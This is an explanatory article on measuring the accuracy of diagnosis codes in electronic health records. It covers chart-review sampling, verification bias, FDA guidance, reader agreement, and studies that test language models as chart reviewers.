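In a random sample, every patient has the same chance of selection, so researchers can calculate all four measures directly from the table of results. But the sample contains few cases. Among 400 random charts from the invented cohort, about 40 patients would be ill, and the code would have marked 24 of them. The estimated sensitivity of 60% would have an interval from 45% to 74%. Only about 28 of the 400 patients would have the code, so the interval for the PPV would also be wide, from about 69% to 94%.

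The rarer the disease, the less precisely a random sample of charts measures a label's sensitivity. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, consider a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 contains about ten cases. If the label finds nine of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%, while the 490 patients without the disease are enough to estimate specificity to within about three points. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 400 charts has about a two in three chance of containing no cases.

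Researchers can review charts from a group in which the illness is more common, but the results then apply to that group. *Validity of algorithms for identifying five chronic conditions in MedicineInsight* reviewed only patients aged 40 and over, among whom the five conditions were about twice as common as in the whole database, so its PPVs are probably higher, and its NPVs lower, than they would be across all ages.

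### Sampling coded and uncoded patients separately

A common compromise is to draw equal numbers of patients with and without the code. For the invented cohort, the result of reading 200 charts from each group would be roughly this:

| | Ill | Well | Charts read | Patients in cohort | Patients per chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code present | 174 | 26 | 200 | 690 | 3.45 |
| Code absent | 9 | 191 | 200 | 9,310 | 46.55 |

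Calculating sensitivity directly from these counts overstates it. The readers found 183 ill patients, and 174 of them had the code, which gives 95%, but the true figure is 60%. Half of the sampled patients have the code, compared with 6.9% of the cohort, so the sample contains far too few of the patients whom the code missed.

To correct this, researchers weight each chart by the number of patients it represents. The 174 confirmed cases stand for 174 × 3.45, or 600 patients. The nine missed cases stand for 9 × 46.55, or 419. Sensitivity is then 600 ÷ 1,019, or 59%, and the small remaining difference from 60% comes from rounding 8.6 expected cases up to nine. Specificity changes in the other direction, from 88% in the unweighted counts to 99%. With *C* for the number of patients who have the code and *U* for the number who do not, the general formula is:

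Sensitivity = (PPV × *C*) ÷ [PPV × *C* + (1 − NPV) × *U*]

PPV and NPV need no correction here, since each describes only one of the two groups and the readers saw a random sample from each group.

The error in the unweighted figure is called verification bias. It arises whenever a patient's chance of being checked for the true condition depends on the label under test. Begg and Greenes published the correction for diagnostic tests in 1983, but Bhasin and colleagues kept finding the uncorrected error in their own validation work and that of their collaborators, and built a free online calculator for it. In their example, an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Readers find 49 cases in 50 flagged charts and three cases in 50 unflagged charts. The unweighted sensitivity is 94.2%, and the weighted sensitivity is 62.0%. In their simulations, the overestimate of sensitivity grows as the illness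 becomes rarer, and it remains severe at low prevalence even when the NPV is 99%.

Weighting removes the bias, but the answer then depends heavily on a handful of charts. Each ill patient whom the readers find among the 200 uncoded charts adds almost 47 people to the estimated number missed:

| Ill patients among 200 uncoded charts | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
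| 4 | 186 | 76% |
| 9 | 419 | 59% |
| 14 | 652 | 48% |

All three counts could easily come from the same cohort. If many teams each drew 200 uncoded charts from it, about 12% would find four or fewer cases, or 14 or more. The 95% interval for nine cases in 200 runs from 2.4% to 8.3%, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 73%. Uncertainty about the coded charts has much less effect, because moving the PPV from one end of its interval to the other changes the sensitivity only from 57% to 60%.

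Published intervals for sensitivity do not always reflect the uncertainty that comes from finding only a few missed cases. Bhasin and colleagues report a corrected sensitivity of 62.0% with an interval of 55.3% to 68.3%, which looks much too narrow for an estimate that depends on three missed cases. Their interval for the NPV, 83.8% to 97.9%, implies that the algorithm missed between 21 and 162 of the 1,000 unflagged patients, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 38% to 82%.

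They also recommend taking extra flagged patients to make both sensitivity and PPV more precise. In the invented cohort, this helps only the PPV, whose interval narrows from 69%–94% with 400 random charts to 82%–91% with 200 coded and 200 uncoded charts. The interval for sensitivity barely changes. Reading 50 coded and 350 uncoded charts would narrow it a little, to about 48%–71%, but widen the interval for the PPV to 75%–94%. Researchers therefore have to decide which measure they need most before they divide up the charts.

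For a rare illness, reviewing 400 charts can't reliably measure sensitivity, however the charts are divided between patients with and without the code. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 patients are ill, and the code marks six of them along with 100 well patients. Its true sensitivity is 60%. Reviewers can check all 106 coded charts, but the four missed patients are among the 9,894 others, and a sample of 200 would include none of them about 92% of the time. The estimated sensitivity would then be 100%. If the sample included one, the estimate would be 11%.

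### Searching a pool of likely cases

For rare conditions, researchers often search broadly for possible cases and review only those charts. The FDA describes this approach for neural tube defects, which are birth defects such as spina bifida. Restricting the search to hospital diagnoses, or to diagnoses with a code for surgical repair, misses many affected infants. Including every related inpatient and outpatient code misses fewer but adds many false positives, which reviewers can remove by checking every chart the search finds.

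If reviewers draw charts only from patients who already have certain codes, they miss cases outside that pool, and readers can mistake the sensitivity measured within it for the sensitivity among all patients. Chu and colleagues drew their charts from patients who already had a specific COPD code, at least three COPD-related codes on separate dates, and a doctor's note. Their algorithm found 33 of the 46 true cases in a test sample from this pool, a sensitivity of 71.7%, and reached 61.4% in a similar pool at a Wisconsin health system. Neither figure includes patients with COPD whom nobody had coded. In the same pool, a simple rule requiring two codes reached a sensitivity of 100%, as expected, since every patient had been chosen for having at least three.

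An algorithm can find a much larger share of the ill patients in the pool than of all ill patients in the cohort. If the pool for the invented cohort consisted of the 690 coded patients, it would contain 600 of the 1,000 ill patients. An algorithm that found 430 of those 600 would find 71.7% of the ill patients in the pool but 43% of all ill patients.

In *Establishment of reliable identification algorithms for acute heart failure*, a 2025 paper on Japanese hospital data, chart reviewers judged a random sample of patients whom a broad first search had picked out. The researchers calculated the number of true negatives by subtracting the true positives, false positives and false negatives from the total number of patients at three hospitals over about three weeks. This method counts anyone with heart failure whom the first search missed as a patient without it, so both the sensitivity and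 the negative predictive value look better than they are.

### Diabetes codes in Madrid

The Madrid study is a worked example with real data. Between 2016 and 2025, the region's public hospitals recorded 4.7 million adult discharges, 19.5% of which had a code for type 2 diabetes. The researchers divided the hospitals into four groups by size and complexity and took about 200 coded admissions from each. They matched each coded admission with an uncoded one from the same group for a patient of the same age and sex. Of the 787 coded patients whose charts they could read, 749 met the diabetes criteria, as did 51 of the 781 uncoded patients.

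| | Counted directly from the sample | Weighted to all discharges | 95% interval after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 95.2% | 94.2% | 92.1% to 96.0% |
| NPV | 93.5% | 94.0% | 91.3% to 96.3% |
| Sensitivity | 93.6% | 79.3% | 72.4% to 86.2% |
| Specificity | 95.1% | 98.5% | 98.0% to 99.0% |

Even the PPV needed weighting in this study, because the researchers had sampled the four hospital groups equally. The largest teaching hospitals supplied 44.6% of all coded discharges but only a quarter of the coded sample. Their codes were also the least accurate, with a PPV of 90.8%, compared with 95.3% to 98.0% in the other groups.

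The uncoded sample needed a further correction. The researchers had matched it to the coded patients, so its patients were older and more often male than uncoded patients in general, and therefore more likely to have diabetes. After weighting by hospital group, an estimated 7.4% of uncoded admissions involved diabetes. Adjusting for age and sex as well lowered the figure to 6.0% and raised the estimated sensitivity from 75.6% to 79.3%. A simple random sample of uncoded admissions would have avoided the problem. The researchers call 79.3% a lower bound because the matched sample may still differ from other uncoded patients in ways they could not correct.

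As with the invented cohort, the last step is to apply the two error rates to all discharges. This gives about 865,000 correctly coded admissions and 226,000 that involved diabetes but had no code, though the second figure depends on 51 charts. By this estimate, 79.3% of the admissions that involved diabetes were coded. Counting codes puts diabetes at 19.5% of discharges, but the better estimate is 23.2%.

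The numbers are even smaller for individual hospital groups, which had between seven and 16 missed cases each. Estimated sensitivity ranged from 70.8% in the largest hospitals to 87.0% in the smallest and most specialised ones. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between groups and conclude that completeness did not differ, but with so few missed cases, their test could easily have failed to detect a real gap of that size. Sensitivity appeared to rise from 70.5% in the first five years to 80.6% in the next five, but this change is uncertain too, because its interval runs from a fall of one point to a rise of nearly 21.

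The 38 false positives are easier to interpret because the researchers reviewed each one. In 28, including the steroid and prediabetes cases described above, diabetes was a plausible diagnosis, but the record did not formally meet the criteria. Four had an autoimmune form of diabetes, and the remaining six had no laboratory value in the diabetic range. Some errors may come from a rule that Spanish coders must use the type 2 code when a doctor writes "diabetes" without giving the type. How serious the errors are depends on the label's purpose. For example, the four autoimmune cases would be correctly labeled for a model meant to find any kind of diabetes.

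### What the FDA and reporting checklists ask for

The FDA's guidance on health records and claims is among the most detailed official advice on checking labels. It covers studies that companies submit to support decisions about drugs and biological products, so it does not apply to developers of a hospital's prediction model. Its recommendations are not legally binding even for the companies.

Companies can check the outcome for every patient in a study, check every patient whom the rule marks as a case, or measure the rule's accuracy in a sample. The FDA considers the first option the most rigorous but accepts that it is often impractical. Its final guidance ties the amount of checking to how certain the answer needs to be, which gives companies more leeway than the September 2021 draft did. A company that uses a sample should justify how it chose the patients, and the sample should be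 large and representative of the patients in the study. A company that relies on someone else's validation should ideally choose one from the same database and a similar population, recent enough that coding habits haven't changed since.

According to the FDA, PPV alone may be enough if the rule misses very few cases. If PPV is moderate or low, chart reviewers may have to check every patient the rule marks. The FDA considers PPV alone inadequate for common events, such as hospital stays for a particular disease, because the rule is likely to produce many false positives and false negatives.

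Whether missed cases or false positives matter more depends on what the study calculates. If it compares the risk of an outcome between two groups, the FDA advises putting specificity ahead of sensitivity. If the outcome affects 10% of patients on one drug and 5% on another, the risk ratio is 2. A rule that finds 60% of the cases in both groups and has no false positives labels 6% and 3% of patients as cases, so the ratio is still 2. If the rule's specificity is 99%, it labels 6.9% and 3.95%, and the ratio falls to 1.75. Missed cases leave the ratio unchanged only if the rule is equally sensitive in both groups, and the FDA warns that it may not be. A doctor who knows which drug a patient is taking may watch more closely for its side effects. The agency therefore recommends that companies plan in advance how to calculate the effect of label errors on their results, and state which accuracy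 measures they will use.

In March 2026 the FDA added international guidance on drug safety studies, *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-Interventional Studies*, and withdrew its own 2013 advice. It describes the new guidance as complementary to its other guidance on such data, so the 2024 recommendations still apply. The FDA now suggests requiring a second diagnosis code, or a matching treatment such as an anticoagulant for a blood clot, instead of relying on a single code.

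A change in FDA policy could make chart review harder to arrange. The law firm Orrick reports in *FDA Removes Significant Barrier to Using Real-World Evidence in Product Submissions* (2025) that since December 2025 the FDA has accepted some medical device applications without requiring data that identify individual patients, and that the agency is considering the same for drugs. Chart reviewers can check a de-identified record against its chart only if the data holder has kept a link between the two.

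Journals rely on reporting checklists. The Madrid team followed STARD 2015, the checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under STARD, authors show how many patients dropped out at each stage, state whether the chart readers knew the result under test, and give the full table of results with confidence intervals. RECORD, a checklist for research on routinely collected health data, covers the many studies that use codes without setting out to test them. Under RECORD, authors list their codes and cite or describe any validation. But RECORD covers only reporting, so a team that never checked its codes can comply by stating that it did not.

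## How far chart reviewers can be trusted, human and machine

A chart review measures a code's errors correctly only if its reviewers classify patients correctly. Even careful reviewers misclassify some patients, because a chart contains only what clinicians looked for, found and wrote down.

### What a chart cannot show

Chart reviewers cannot find an illness that nobody looked for, because the chart has no record of it. In the invented cohort of 10,000 patients, 80 of the 1,000 ill patients never sought care, and another 120 did but never had the right test. Someone who read all 10,000 charts would count those 200 people as healthy. The same reader could find the other 200 ill patients who have no diagnosis code, because their test results are on file.

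A chart can also contain the same mistake as the code. Of the 90 patients who have the code but not the illness, 25 have the code because a clinician misdiagnosed them. Their notes describe the illness and its treatment, so a reader would probably confirm the code. The reader would then count 825 ill patients: 600 with a correct code, 25 with a wrong one and 200 without a code.

| Measure of the code | True value | Value from chart review |
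|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60.0% | 75.8% |
| Specificity | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| PPV | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| NPV | 95.7% | 97.9% |

All four figures are too high, even though the reader followed the protocol perfectly. Reading more charts would not help, because the notes come from the same clinicians whose judgement produced the codes. Some of the anaemic participants in UK Biobank are real examples of the missing 200. Only the study's own blood test revealed their anaemia, so a reader with only their ordinary medical records would have had no reason to count them as ill.

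Records of care at other hospitals are often missing too. In *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) had Stanford oncologists read the records of 100 patients with breast cancer, but told them to leave out notes from elsewhere that they could open only through a separate viewer. Published studies do not always explain which records their reviewers could see. The 2026 review *Validating exacerbations of asthma in electronic health records* covers three studies in which clinicians checked asthma codes against charts. The review could not determine whether those clinicians had the complete records, or whether they were the patients' own doctors and so were checking their own diagnoses.

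Long charts can also lead reviewers to make mistakes. The median chart in the Stanford study ran to about 3,100 pages. In *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation* (Ostropolets, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2023), four clinicians at Columbia University read charts without a detailed protocol. They made some errors because old entries were buried under years of notes, many of them duplicates. For example, they counted patients as having the lung disease COPD when notes from ten or more years earlier recorded asthma, which should have ruled those patients out. Haste may have contributed, since they spent an average of 67 minutes on 20 charts, just over three minutes each.

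Some facts rarely appear in the chart. One study cited in *When algorithms infer gender* found that only 10% of patients had anything entered in the fields for sexual orientation or gender identity. The online guide Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests that the best evidence for mental health conditions is often the patient's own account or an expert clinician's observation.

### When the chart gives no answer

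Reviewers sometimes cannot tell from a chart whether a patient has a disease. Ramey, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to autoimmune disorders is associated with increased Alzheimer's disease risk*, identified Alzheimer's disease from billing codes at the University of California, San Francisco, then checked the notes of 50 randomly chosen people from their study groups. They could determine from the notes whether 40 of them had Alzheimer's. The other ten had dementia, but their notes did not make clear whether it was Alzheimer's or another form. Five of those ten had an Alzheimer's code.

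The headline PPV of 0.82 leaves those ten people out. The published percentages imply the counts below, which show how much depends on that choice:

| How the ten unclear charts are counted | PPV | NPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 9 of 11 (82%) | 29 of 29 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| None has Alzheimer's | 9 of 16 (56%) | 34 of 34 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| All have Alzheimer's | 14 of 16 (88%) | 29 of 34 (85%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
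| Only the five without a code have it | 9 of 16 (56%) | 29 of 34 (85%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

Ramey and colleagues report a PPV between 0.6 and 0.9, from the second and third rows. They think the ten are probably a mixture. The last row shows the mixture least favourable to the code, which lowers the sensitivity to 64%, below the 74% minimum of their published range.

Leaving out unclear charts usually makes a code look more accurate than it is, because patients who are hard for a reviewer to classify were probably hard for their doctors too. Even without this bias, chance has a large effect in such a small sample. Nine correct codes out of 11 in the 40 clear charts would be compatible with a true PPV from 52% to 95%.

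### Measuring agreement between readers

If two readers often reach different verdicts on the same chart, at least one of them is often wrong. Simple percentage agreement is a poor measure of this, because two readers who both answer "not ill" almost every time will agree often whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

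A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

Suppose two readers each go through the same 100 charts, drawn at random from the invented cohort:

| | Reader B: ill | Reader B: not ill | Total |
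|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: ill | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Reader A: not ill | 3 | 85 | 88 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

Suppose two readers review the same 100 randomly chosen charts. One judges 12 patients ill, the other judges 11 ill, and they agree on 93 charts. If each had given out the same number of "ill" verdicts at random, both would have said "ill" on 1.3% of charts (0.12 × 0.11) and "not ill" on 78.3% (0.88 × 0.89), for a chance agreement of 79.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.930 − 0.796) ÷ (1 − 0.796), or 0.66. With the same 93% agreement in a sample where half the patients were ill, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.86. A kappa from a balanced sample therefore can't be compared directly with one from a random sample.

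The Columbia study measured agreement for four conditions, with two clinicians reading 20 charts for each:

| Condition | Charts agreed on | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute appendicitis | 19 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| COPD | 16 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.92 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 14 of 20 | 0.40 | below 0.1 to 0.78 |
| End-stage kidney disease | 12 of 20 | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 |

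Appendicitis is easy to judge from a chart because it usually leads to an operation and a laboratory report on the appendix. For COPD, some patients had no breathing test and others had contradictory results. Kappa for kidney disease was negative, even though end-stage disease seems easy to recognize. An algorithm had already picked every patient as a likely case, which raised chance agreement to about 64%, slightly above the 60% that the readers achieved. With only 20 charts per condition, the confidence intervals are wide. Agreement was clearly lower for kidney disease than for appendicitis or COPD, but the other differences could be due to chance.

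Doctors can disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, because no single test establishes it. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent intensive care specialists five written cases and asked them to place each in one of five categories, from "none of the above" to septic shock. The specialists often chose different categories for the same case.

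Hospitals in the United States must report how well they treat sepsis, under a measure called SEP-1. A reviewer follows 63 steps to decide from the chart whether the hospital gave the required care on time. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which three reviewers judged the same cases from three hospitals. Their kappa for whether a case passed was 0.39, and they agreed on when the sepsis began in only 36% of cases. The National Quality Forum, which assesses such measures, advises against using any data element with a kappa below 0.41.

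Kappa can be very low for a rare finding even when readers seldom disagree. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026), a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist checked 100 clinic notes for 17 symptoms and signs. For overactive reflexes, they agreed on 94 notes, but kappa was −0.02 because the student marked one note and the neurologist marked five different ones. For falls, which notes usually mention outright, kappa was 0.84.

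Neither a high percentage nor a high kappa proves that the readers are right. Two readers who both believe a mistaken note agree perfectly.

### Alternatives to one reader's verdict

An expert panel is the usual remedy for weak reference standards, which Campbell and colleagues found in nearly half of the studies they reviewed. If each reader is right about 90% of charts and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote of three is right about 97% of the time, and a vote of five about 99%. But if an error comes from the chart itself, every reader makes it and voting does not remove it. Panels also multiply the cost, and a tie-breaker who is already one of the readers is not independent. In the multiple sclerosis study, the neurologist settled the 165 disagreements with the student and kept the neurologist's own first answer in 93 of them.

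Latent class models take a different approach and assume that no test is perfect. They treat the true condition as a hidden ("latent") fact about each patient and estimate it from the way several imperfect measures agree and disagree. Suppose researchers have three yes-or-no measures for everyone in the invented cohort: the code, a prescription and a laboratory result. With *p* for the share of patients who are ill, and Se and Sp for each measure's sensitivity and specificity, the share of patients positive on all three is:

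*p* × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

If the prescription has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%, and the laboratory result 80% and 95%, about 240 ill patients and almost no well ones would be positive on all three. The model works backwards from the number of patients with each combination of results to the values of *p*, sensitivity and specificity that best reproduce those numbers. Three measures have eight possible combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so they give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are *p*, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two measures give only three numbers for five unknowns, so the model has no unique solution unless researchers add information, for example from a second population where the illness is more or less common and the measures are equally accurate.

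The formula multiplies the sensitivities together, which is valid only if the measures err independently among ill patients (and likewise among well ones). Measures from health records often break this assumption. Suppose the researchers replaced the laboratory result with a mention in the notes. The code, the prescription and the note would then all depend on whether a doctor recognised the illness, which happened for 720 of the 1,000 ill patients. Leaving false positives aside, the model would find a hidden group of 720 patients, estimate that 7.2% of the cohort is ill, and put the code's sensitivity at 600 ÷ 720, or 83%. It would fit the data perfectly, but the hidden group would include only the ill patients whom doctors had diagnosed. To avoid this, at least one measure must not depend on the doctor's judgement.

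Measuring everyone, as UK Biobank did with blood samples, avoids the problem of missing tests. This suits conditions that a blood test or scan can largely define, but few health systems test people without symptoms. Researchers can also ask patients about the facts that patients know best. One study in *When algorithms infer gender* checked its rule against what 1.5 million US veterans had reported about themselves on a website or a benefits form.

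### How a language model reads a chart

Language models can review far more charts than people can, but they work from the same records. Few models can take in a whole chart at once, so researchers usually select part of it. KEEPER, which Ostropolets and colleagues built to help human reviewers, extracts only coded data relevant to one disease: symptoms, earlier diagnoses, tests, drugs and complications, each from a fixed period around the diagnosis. For appendicitis, that could include nausea in the previous month and an operation afterwards. The Columbia clinicians took less than half as long with these summaries as with full charts, and agreed on 91% of patients rather than 76%. In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* (2025), Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues gave language models the same kind of summary.

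The process has three steps:

1. The program turns the summary into text and sends it to the model with a question, such as whether the patient has osteoporosis.
2. The model returns the evidence for and against, a short account of the case and a final yes or no. The program counts a failure to choose as a no.
3. The researchers compare the answer with clinicians' verdicts. For most of the test patients, that was the majority vote of five reviewers who had read the same summaries.

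Schuemie and colleagues developed the instructions on 358 deliberately difficult patients, whom a single reviewer had classified. They added one instruction at a time and measured GPT-4's accuracy after each:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| Also discuss the evidence | 98.0% | 7.3% |
| Also write an account of the case | 97.5% | 19.4% |
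| Also remember that a diagnosis code is not enough | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Also follow rules for doubtful cases | 86.8% | 83.9% |
| Also consider two worked examples | 82.8% | 73.4% |

When asked the plain question, GPT-4 accepted almost every recorded diagnosis, so it would have confirmed nearly all of the code's false positives. Telling it that a code alone was not enough to confirm a diagnosis improved its reviews far more than asking it to reason. The worked examples made its reviews worse, and the researchers dropped them.

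In tests, the models' sensitivity ranged from 78% to 98% and their specificity from 48% to 98%, depending on the model and the set of patients. Their average of the two measures was about the same as that of individual human reviewers. Humans and models both struggled with hepatitis A, probably because the insurance claims showed that a doctor had ordered a hepatitis panel but not the result.

Hier and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the free text of the multiple sclerosis notes. The model received one complete note at a time, with written definitions of the 17 symptoms and signs, and returned "present" or "absent" for each, with a supporting passage from the note. They compared its answers with the labels that the student and the neurologist had produced. Averaged across the 17 features, the model's sensitivity was 92% and its PPV 73%. The neurologist's figures were 78% and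 92%, but these were helped by the neurologist's role in settling disagreements. The model also marked overactive reflexes as present in all five notes where the neurologist had found them, and in one more, so the student had probably missed them.

For the sepsis measure, Boussina and colleagues wrote the 63 steps as a computer program and used a model only where a step depended on free text. At each such step, the program searched the patient's notes for the six most relevant passages and sent them to the model with the official instructions. The system classified each case as a pass, a fail or outside the measure. It gave the same answer in 90 of 100 cases that the University of California, San Diego had already reported to Medicare, a kappa of 0.82. That is much higher than the kappa of 0.39 between human reviewers, but the two figures come from different cases and slightly different questions.

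*Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) had the weakest result. It used records from Eli Lilly's clinical trials, in which a committee of experts decides whether each death was cardiovascular. One model extracted events and dates, and GPT-4 then considered possible causes in turn, including heart attack, stroke, heart failure and causes unrelated to the heart, before giving a verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 68% of deaths. One likely reason for the disagreements is that the first model found only 71% of the relevant events, so GPT-4 never received the rest. Another model scored GPT-4's reasoning 0.98 for logical consistency but 0.31 for getting the timing right, so reasoning that reads well is weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

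In these and other studies, models do best when the answer is written in the chart and worst when they have to weigh evidence. Schwartz (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, used a model to copy pain scores from the notes of 26 patients, and 92% matched the human record exactly. In the Stanford study, the best model agreed with the oncologist on 99% of patients about whether their cancer had returned, but on 91% about its stage, which often has to be pieced together from several documents. The GPT models in *irAE-GPT* (2026) found most side effects of cancer immunotherapy in the records of 442 patients, but were poor at judging whether the drug had caused them. The studies used models of different ages, so task difficulty explains only part of the gap, and current models would probably do better on the hardest tasks.

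### When the model and the human disagree

Disagreements with the reference standard count as the model's errors, even though the human reviewer is often wrong. Hier and colleagues rechecked the 83 findings that GPT-5.2 had marked and the reference labels had not, and judged 45 of them probably correct. In one example, the human readers had not counted "spastic paraparesis" as weakness or spasticity. In 16 cases the model had marked a finding that the note ruled out, and in most of the others it had inferred too much, for example spasticity from a prescription for baclofen, a muscle relaxant. Counting the 45 as correct would raise the model's PPV, pooled across all findings, from 76% to 89%.

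In the sepsis study, a physician reviewed the ten disagreements and sided with the model in four. The human reviewers had overlooked a documented infection in two cases and an abnormal clotting test in another. The model's mistakes included treating palliative radiotherapy as a decision to give comfort care only. Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RadOnc-GPT*, traced a larger share of disagreements to human error in cancer records at the Mayo Clinic. Their model disagreed with the doctors' labels for 48 of 395 patients, and independent oncologists blamed the labels in 30 cases, blamed the model in 13 and were undecided in five.

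Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's measured accuracy but never lower it. In the Mayo study, nobody reviewed the 347 patients on whom the model and the label agreed. If both were wrong about 5% of them, the model made 17 further errors, more than the 13 that the oncologists attributed to it. Boussina and colleagues used a better design, in which their physician also checked a random tenth of the agreed cases. The physician confirmed all of them, but there were only nine.

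Comparing models with a second human reader is fairer. Dickerson and colleagues asked two oncologists to list each patient's cancer drugs independently, and measured overlap as the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The second oncologist's lists overlapped with the first's by 95% on average, and the two best models' lists by 91% and 90%. Reconstructing which drugs a patient took together, and in what order, was harder. The second oncologist scored 86% on this, and the two models scored 77% and 73%. All four models did better than the research coordinators who had previously done this work.

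### Scale, consistency and shared mistakes

The strongest argument for machine review is that it can cover patients without a diagnosis code, whom human reviewers can seldom afford to check in large numbers. Schuemie and colleagues sampled 25,000 patients whose insurance claims showed any sign of rheumatoid arthritis, such as a relevant symptom, test or diagnosis. GPT-4 reviewed them in 92 hours for about $900. Human review, at a typical price of $100 per chart, would have cost $2.5 million. An established case definition had a PPV of 56.5% and a sensitivity of 93.0% when measured against the 360 patients GPT-4 classified as true cases.

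Those two figures depend on how many of the 360 had the disease. Because cases were rare, about 250 of the 360 would be false positives at a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%. The random test set contained 25 patients for rheumatoid arthritis, far too few to tell a specificity of 99% from one of 99.9%. The reported interval for the PPV, 52.4% to 60.5%, accounts for the number of patients but not for the model's errors. Researchers therefore still need people to review a sample of the model's verdicts, and can combine those reviews statistically with the remaining verdicts.

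Others are already using the method. In April 2026, members of OHDSI, an international network for research on health records, used KEEPER and language models to build a reference set for heart attacks and test eight case definitions against it, according to slides from OHDSI's *Phenotype Aphril* (2026). The programme's stated aims for 2026 included comparing the models with ordinary chart review.

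Machine reviewers can also be more consistent than people. The sepsis system gave identical classifications in three separate runs, whereas two people, or one person on two different days, may read the same chart differently. But a consistent reviewer also repeats its mistakes. If a model takes every baclofen prescription as evidence of spasticity, it makes the same error for every patient who takes the drug for something else. A second model may not catch such errors. The two best models in the Stanford study agreed with each other about as closely as the two oncologists did, and models that receive the same passages will miss the same outside records.

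Labels can be tested without relying on fallible readers by checking how well they predict an event that nobody has to interpret. Lee, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this with deaths in hospital in *Application of EMR data-based LLM-based Disease Identification Framework*. They labelled the illnesses of 10,659 randomly chosen adult patients, 717 of whom died, in three ways. A model predicting death had an AUROC of 0.66 with labels from ICD codes, 0.71 with labels from human chart review, and 0.76 with labels from a language model. If human review had been the standard, the test could not have shown the language model's labels doing better. But death is an indirect test. Lee and colleagues point out that labels drawn from the full record can reflect how severe a disease is, and severity helps predict death even if the labels are no better at determining who has the disease.

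Overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups of patients. Schuemie and colleagues report results by disease and Hier and colleagues by symptom, but neither breaks them down by patients' sex, race or age. Dickerson and colleagues came closer when they ran their system unchanged on 97 young women with early breast cancer and found similar accuracy on two questions. Differences are likely wherever one group's charts contain less information, for example because its members move between hospitals or see a doctor less often. Suppose the invented cohort consists of two groups of 5,000, each with 500 ill patients, and a machine reader finds 80% of the ill patients in the group with fuller notes and 60% in the other. It would report that 8% of the first group and 6% of the second are ill, although the true figure is 10% in both. Human readers of the same charts would probably make a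 similar error, so comparing the machine with them would not reveal it.

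## What a model learns from a wrong label

A model trained on a diagnosis code learns to predict the code. If the code's errors fall equally on all kinds of patients, the model can still rank patients correctly by their risk of illness. If some kinds of patients are more likely to be ill without a code, the model learns that pattern and underestimates their risk.

### Errors that do not depend on the patient

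Take all the patients who share the same features *x*, such as age, past diagnoses and test results, and let P(ill | *x*) be the share of them who are ill. The code marks the ill ones at a rate equal to its sensitivity and the well ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. The share with the code is therefore

P(label = 1 | *x*) = sensitivity × P(ill | *x*) + (1 − specificity) × [1 − P(ill | *x*)]

Collecting the terms that contain P(ill | *x*) gives

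P(label = 1 | *x*) = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × P(ill | *x*)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version in which sensitivity and specificity can vary with *x*. If they are the same for every patient, the relation is a straight line. For the invented cohort, with its sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 99%, the chance of having the code is 1% plus 0.59 times the chance of being ill:

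| True risk of illness | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having the code | 1.0% | 4.0% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 30.5% | 60.0% |

If the code is better than chance as a label, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%, patients with a higher risk of illness have a higher chance of getting it. A model that learned each patient's chance of the code perfectly would therefore rank patients correctly by their risk of illness.

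But the predicted risks are wrong. Suppose a hospital offers a treatment to everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. The model predicts 10% for patients whose true risk is 15.3%, because 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.153 is 0.10. The hospital would not offer the treatment to patients with a true risk between 10% and 15.3%. If the hospital knows the code's sensitivity and specificity, for example from a chart review, it can reverse the formula and recover the true risks.

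Testing such a model against the code also makes it look worse than it is. A model that ranks patients by illness with an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUROC of only about 0.75 against the invented code, because 13% of the coded patients are well and 4.3% of the uncoded ones are ill. In general, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1, which is 0.83 here.

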